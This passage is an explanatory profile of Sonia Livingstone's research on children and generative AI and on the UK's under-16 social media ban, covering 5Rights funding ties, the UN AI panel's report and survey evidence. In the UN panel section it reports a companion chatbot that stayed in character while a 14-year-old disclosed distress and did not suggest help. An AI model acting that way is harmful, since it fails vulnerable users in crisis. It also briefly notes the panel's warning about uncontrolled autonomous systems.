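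The children used GenAI for homework, writing, entertainment and sometimes emotional support, and they valued it for ideas and language practice. Many had received inaccurate answers or seen biased or harmful content. According to LSE's *Children and young people across the world call for safer, fairer AI* (2025), most used free versions, which had weaker safeguards and collected a lot of data. Few had guidance from adults.

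Language made a difference, as it had in the European interviews. Kruakae Pothong, who led the Thai study, reported that children got worse answers in Thai than in English and argued that this undermined their right to education. In India, Usha Raman of the University of Hyderabad found that GenAI had quickly become normal because companies had added it to products children already used. Schools there seldom discussed how to use it safely or ethically.

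Jamai, a 17-year-old in Kenya, said parents, government and developers shared responsibility for fixing these problems. Manisha, 16, from India, thought people had already put "an inordinate amount of trust" in technology companies by letting them store private photographs. Other teenagers asked for better privacy controls, support for more languages and clearer information about risks.

Sixty interviews can show how children reason about GenAI and what kinds of trouble they run into, but not whether Kenyan teenagers in general differ from Brazilian ones. They also cannot show how many children in these countries use GenAI, because the researchers recruited only users.

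### Working with a campaign

5Rights uses this research in its campaigning. In July 2026, 5Rights Foundation (2026) published a statement on AI that listed the four-country study in its references. The statement also argued, much as the audit had, that schools should introduce AI on evidence of educational benefit. Digital Futures for Children describes its purpose as supporting "an evidence base for advocacy", and when Livingstone launched the Centre, she presented the combination of LSE's research and 5Rights' advocacy as a strength.

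Readers still have reason to be careful, because 5Rights campaigns for stricter rules on digital products, and an audit that finds failings in those products helps its case. 5Rights paid for the audit, its staff helped run the youth workshop, and the young people came from its own network of ambassadors. Kidron gave the authors feedback. She has also co-written research for the Centre, including a 2024 review, with Livingstone and Miriam Rahali, of smartphone policies in schools. These ties may influence which questions the Centre asks and which results it emphasises, though they don't make the findings wrong.

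5Rights and LSE name the Centre's funders and aims in their public descriptions of it, but do not explain there who chooses its research questions or whether 5Rights can object to a report before publication. The studies do have some outside checks. LSE's ethics committee approved both 2025 projects, and anonymous reviewers commented on the audit. Its authors also published their results for each right, including the many rights on which they could not reach a verdict.

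5Rights refuses money from technology companies and their charitable arms, according to the 5Rights Foundation's *Transparency*. This policy avoids the kind of conflict Livingstone had with the industry funders of her 1990s study. But as a campaign group, 5Rights still has interests, even if it doesn't profit from them.

In 2025, Livingstone and Kim Sylwander published a study of the general comment's impact on UN reviews of countries' records. Livingstone had helped to write the comment, so researchers with no part in the drafting would be better placed to judge whether it has changed much.

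The UK government's *Register of interests for the members of the Expert Panel* (2026) covers the academics advising ministers on children's lives online. Livingstone declared that she did not believe any of her research or commentary was a conflict of interest. Her entry mentions neither the Centre nor her post at LSE, although Amy Orben, a Cambridge researcher on the same panel, listed her paid seat on the Centre's advisory board. Livingstone was not hiding her directorship, which is on her public LSE profile, but it belonged in the register too.

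## What does she say about AI and about banning children from social media?

LSE (2026) announced on 13 February that Livingstone had joined the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN General Assembly created the panel in 2025 to give governments a shared account of AI's capabilities, benefits and dangers. In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes its mandate as strictly scientific. Members record where researchers agree and disagree but do not tell governments which policies to adopt.

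The UN chose the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 applicants, according to *Protecting children in the age of AI*, an interview with Livingstone by UNRIC, the UN's information centre for western Europe. Most members are computer scientists or engineers, according to the biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members*, and several work for technology companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Livingstone belongs to one of the panel's seven working groups, which covers human rights, information and democracy. She wants the panel to consult children around the world and give their views real weight.

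### Her views on AI

In the UNRIC interview, Livingstone was most critical of what companies and offenders already do. She said that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, were "hoovering up" children's data without consent and without regard for the fact that it came from children. She called AI-made sexual abuse material one of the most shocking and visible harms. Some of it comes from "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes.

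She was less certain about how AI affects children's minds. She wondered whether companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, were changing children's idea of what a human being is, and whether damage to mental health might appear only in 10 or 20 years. She said nobody knows. She had seen no decline in young people's critical thinking, "let alone a decline attributable to uses of AI". Teenagers interviewed for EU Kids Online were more worried, and their most common fear was that GenAI made them lazy.

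UNRIC reports that she thinks AI has helped some pupils with disabilities, though she wants more research. She objected that companies develop AI tools without involving teachers or child specialists. She called AI in education "promising" but would not yet call it beneficial. This fits her research centre's audit of five AI tools, which found few studies that could show whether pupils learned more.

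Livingstone sat on the scientific review panel for the UK government's guidance on screen use for children under five, published in March 2026. The guidance advises parents to keep young children away from AI tools, toys and chatbots, including those made for their age group, until researchers know more. Livingstone said there were no toolkits yet for parents of older children. She advised them to talk and listen to their children, so that a child with a problem would want to come to them.

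### What the UN panel reported

The panel published its preliminary report in July 2026. Its members broadly agree with the findings, but the panel does not expect each member to endorse every point. So Livingstone's name on the report is weak evidence that she holds any particular view in it.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI said that AI could help children get information, learn and express themselves with the right safeguards, but that current systems amplified the risks to them. It cited an estimate that images of 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South had been turned into sexualised deepfakes. It also cited the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, which had assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos in 2025. The first figure estimates victims and the second counts files that analysts examined,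 so they can't be used to check each other.

The panel found that companion chatbots can reduce loneliness in the short term about as well as human contact, but can also create dependence and respond badly in a crisis. It described the case of a 14-year-old boy who took his own life after a long, sexualised exchange with a chatbot. His mother testified to the US Congress that the chatbot stayed in character when he disclosed his distress and did not suggest that he get help. The panel was also concerned that AI toys could displace the human contact young children need.

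Many frameworks for governing AI do not explicitly consider children. The panel saw promise in child rights impact assessments, in which a company or government works out how a product or policy will affect children's rights. It also said that barring minors from all generative AI would interfere with useful applications in education and healthcare and would not protect adults. It wanted laws that give companies reasons to build safer systems. Livingstone makes a similar argument about social media, but the panel does not say who wrote the passage.

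The panel also warned that AI could lead to catastrophic outcomes, partly because nobody has reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems. Bengio repeated the warning in a United Nations press release (2026). Livingstone took no position on catastrophic risk in the UNRIC interview or in her statement on joining the panel. She told UNRIC only that some circles seemed "intensely dystopian and anxious" about AI, while others wanted innovation for its own sake.

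The panel plans shorter briefs on particular subjects and a first full report in 2027. It said that governments can act on AI before the evidence is clear, or wait for it and perhaps act too late. The same problem arises well beyond AI, and the argument about age bans is largely about whether acting too early or too late is worse.

### Her case against a quick ban

Australia began the first national ban on social media accounts for under-16s on 10 December 2025. The following month, the House of Lords voted for a similar ban in the UK. On 23 January, Livingstone (2026) replied in *The UK shouldn't rush to a social media ban* that the country needed more evidence first and should hear from the children concerned.

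The next day, a personal blog posted *Children's Needs and Rights* (2026) without a byline. It is probably a copy of her article, because the date, subject and argument match. If so, her main point was that researchers had plenty of evidence of both benefits and harms from social media, but none that bans improve children's lives. That was correct, but Australia's ban was only six weeks old, so nobody could have had such evidence yet.

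She also put four questions to ministers:

- Which services would they ban? Australia had revised its list several times, and children there could still watch TikTok and YouTube without logging in.
- Why 16? Most services already set a minimum age of 13, and older teenagers use social media to learn about politics while Parliament debates giving them the vote.
- Would age checks work? Australia had assessed 61 methods and found problems with all of them. In the UK, 82% of children aged 10 to 12 used social media despite the existing limit.
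- What would society offer children instead? She thought it elitist to tell them to play in nature or read quietly at home when many lead constrained and difficult lives.

She wrote that an age limit of 13 fitted scientific evidence that early teenagers are at peak risk. This is a weak point in her argument, because if risk peaks at that age, the limit lets children onto social media when they are most at risk.

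Both sides can also use the 82% figure. Critics of a ban cite it to show that children ignore age limits, while supporters can say that nobody has seriously enforced one. Livingstone wanted the government to enforce existing law. She conceded that the Online Safety Act 2023 had not clearly made social media much safer, and many charities blamed Ofcom, the regulator, for failing to apply it properly.

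The guidance for under-fives advises parents to avoid AI until researchers know more, whereas Livingstone wanted researchers to know more about social media before the law excluded teenagers from it. These positions are compatible because advice to parents is not a prohibition, and a toddler loses less without a chatbot than a 15-year-old loses without a way to reach friends. But they place the burden of proof on opposite sides, so it has to shift at some age between 5 and 15.

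### Where 5Rights and Kidron stand

5Rights Foundation, the charity that funds Livingstone's research centre, also opposes a blanket ban but favours some strict age limits. Its *Access restrictions to protect children and their rights in the digital environment* (2026) called on the EU to prohibit personalised services for under-13s by default. These services use a child's data to choose what the child sees, and include social media, many games and AI chatbots. 5Rights would make exceptions for services with proven benefits to children, under strict safeguards.

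For teenagers, it called for age-dependent limits on risky features. It also proposed excluding companies from the EU market if they exploit children. 5Rights and supporters of a ban therefore disagree mainly about 13- to 15-year-olds.

5Rights warned that a ban on social media alone would probably push children towards games, AI and other poorly regulated services. It based this on a 2025 statement by EU Kids Online, Livingstone's own network, so her agreement with the charity does not independently confirm the claim.

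Kidron told MPs in March that she objected to the word "ban" because it puts the restriction on children, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). She said companies with unsafe products should have no access to children. She added that parents would be very disappointed if the government did nothing, and that 16- and 17-year-olds were also vulnerable. Kim Sylwander, who works at the Centre with Livingstone, told the same hearing that a ban might push children into less regulated parts of the internet.

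### The case for a ban

Rebecca Foljambe, a family doctor who founded Health Professionals for Safer Screens, told the MPs that there was "more than enough" evidence to act. She said doctors were seeing lost sleep, symptoms of eating disorders and self-harm, while academic research took too long and rarely looked at health. She compared social media with tobacco, which doctors had established was harmful by judging how strong, consistent and plausible the link was, and whether the smoking came first. She thought research on social media had reached the same point.

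Other specialists disagree. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to speculation of a ban on social media for under-16s*, Holly Bear, a psychiatry researcher at Oxford, called the evidence on mental health mixed and largely correlational. She said the effects depend more on what children see and do online than on access alone.

Even if Foljambe is right about the harm, a ban might not reduce it. Children may move to other services or keep using the same ones secretly. Emily Darlington, an MP at the hearing, had surveyed 500 teenagers aged 14 to 16 in Milton Keynes. Most of the damaging material and approaches from strangers they described were on YouTube and the gaming platform Roblox. A ban limited to conventional social media would not have covered all of this.

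Frank Young, chief executive of the parents' charity Parentkind, made an argument for a ban that depends less on medical evidence. In the charity's polling, 67% of parents supported a full ban and seven in ten said it would make their lives easier. With a ban, parents could tell their children that the law forbade them to use social media. Young expected some children to evade the ban, but he thought it would gradually change what families consider normal, as seat-belt laws did.

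This is the strongest argument for a ban, because it addresses a problem one family cannot solve alone. A child who leaves Instagram while everyone else stays may lose touch with friends, but would lose much less if the whole class left too. The argument works only if most children do leave.

In *What We Get Wrong About Children and Social Media*, Veli Hillman of Goldsmiths, University of London, answered the objection that bans violate children's rights. She pointed out that the law already keeps children from driving, drinking alcohol and watching pornography, and argued that protection should come first where children cannot give meaningful consent. The comparison is less convincing for services that children also use to get information and talk to friends, activities the UNCRC protects.

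Terry Flew, an Australian media scholar, debated the issue with Livingstone at LSE in May. In *To age-gate or not to age-gate?*, Flew criticised academics who treated public support for age limits as a moral panic, because this implied that worried parents were deluded. He also asked who had the political will to carry out the critics' alternatives, since forcing the largest technology companies to change their business models would meet at least as much opposition as age limits would, including from the US government.

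That is a serious problem for Livingstone, because her preferred solution depends on regulation that she says has worked poorly so far. A ban has the same problem, since the same regulator has to make the same companies comply. Her LSE colleague Nick Couldry went further in *Social media age bans will fail because they are not radical enough* (2026) and wanted governments to ban the companies' business models.

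Children's organisations also disagree about a ban. The Children's Society (2026) said that services should be made safer instead. Young people had told the charity that a ban would make it harder for them to report something bad online, because they would fear being told they should not have been there. The Children's Commissioner for England, who represents children's interests to government, said she would support a ban if ministers could enforce it and designed it with children.

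### What children told EU Kids Online

In June 2026, Livingstone published *European children's use, views and worries on age bans on social media* with Elisabeth Staksrud and Kjartan Ólafsson. This EU Kids Online report used answers from 29,169 children aged 9 to 16 in 19 European countries. Thirty-three percent said they would feel safer online with age restrictions, and 45% disagreed.

LSE's *Social media bans risk excluding children from important opportunities* (2026) added that 47% thought a ban would take away their own responsibility to decide. It also reported that "a majority" agreed that a ban would limit their freedom and rights, but the figures it gave, 26% who strongly agreed and 19% who somewhat agreed, add up to 45%, less than a majority.

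In six countries, 34% of children aged 9 to 11 and 70% of those aged 12 to 14 had a social media profile, so many of the children surveyed would lose something under a ban. The children worried most about other things, such as illness or death in the family, war, school and finding a job. A ban might take more away from poorer children but also protect them more, because they were more likely than better-off children to look online for information about mental health, and twice as likely to look for new contacts or share some information about themselves publicly.

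Other surveys found more support for age limits. FRA, the EU's agency for fundamental rights, found that 74% of adults wanted to ban social media up to a certain age. Most of the 531 respondents aged 15 to 17 also wanted an age limit. They were older than most of the children in the EU Kids Online survey, and many would keep their own accounts under such a limit. The questions were also different, and a teenager can think a limit is sensible for younger children without expecting to feel safer.

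Both adults and children find narrower rules easier to accept. In UK surveys by the polling company Savanta, 75% of parents and 76% of children and young people agreed that restricting features such as contact with strangers and location sharing would make children safer.

We can't tell from these opinions what a ban would do, because children may not notice that they are safer, or may feel safer while using something worse. Livingstone said the evidence showed that bans "will restrict" opportunities that children value, but she and her co-authors had measured what children do now. The most frequent activity was talking to friends, much of which could continue under a ban that exempts messaging apps. They concluded more cautiously that bans might reduce some risks for some younger children but were unlikely to be enough by themselves.

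### Early evidence from Australia

Social media companies closed 4.7 million accounts in response to Australia's ban, according to eSafety, the Australian online safety regulator (cited in University of Oxford, 2026). The university also noted signs that some children had downloaded other apps.

Parents' answers suggest a smaller change. According to Flew, the regulator reported in March that the share of parents with at least one child on social media had fallen from almost half to nearly a third. Among parents whose child had an account on a given platform before the ban, about seven in ten said the child still had one.

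Both results can be true, because a child may have had several accounts, or opened a new one after a platform closed the old one. Parents may also have missed some accounts, since Livingstone found in 2004 that teenagers often hide what they do online.

After three months, the ban had reduced use, but it had not emptied the platforms of children, as Young's argument requires it to do. Norms may take longer to change, and better age checks could help. The figures do not measure whether children were happier, slept better or came to less harm.

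### The UK's decision

On 15 June 2026, four days after LSE publicised the children's survey, the UK government announced a ban for under-16s modelled on Australia's. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move* (2026) cited a consultation with more than 116,000 responses, in which nine in ten parents supported a ban. People choose whether to answer a consultation, so Parentkind's 67% is probably a better guide to what parents in general think.

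Keir Starmer announced his resignation as prime minister a week later (Law, *Is a Social Media Ban for Under 16s a Panacea*, 2026). His successor, Andy Burnham, kept the policy, and ministers scheduled the regulations to go before Parliament on 8 December. The ban is due to start on 26 May 2027 (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *Childhood first*, 2026). The government expects it to cover eleven platforms, including YouTube, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat, Discord and Pinterest. Ofcom will publish the final list in May. Messaging apps and educational services will stay open to children.

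The plan addresses some of Livingstone's questions. It defines the banned services by features such as infinite feeds. Ministers intend to propose rules by May against offering such features without an account, which would close the gap she had noticed in Australia. Further rules would restrict livestreaming and contact with strangers on a wider range of services, including games. The government has also pointed to a £450 million fund for youth services and plans for up to 250 youth hubs.

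Her question about age checks remains open. In October, Ofcom backed four methods. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UK social media ban* that many adults would have to prove their age too. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport says in its *Fact sheet* (2026) that many other adults will not have to, for instance because they have held an account for more than 16 years.

The government is also extending age limits to AI. In June, it announced a minimum age of 18 for "romantic companion" chatbots, which simulate a sexual relationship, and restrictions for under-18s on similar functions in other chatbots. These limits are much narrower than the ban on all generative AI for minors that the UN panel warned against, and narrower than 5Rights' proposal to keep under-13s off personalised chatbots.
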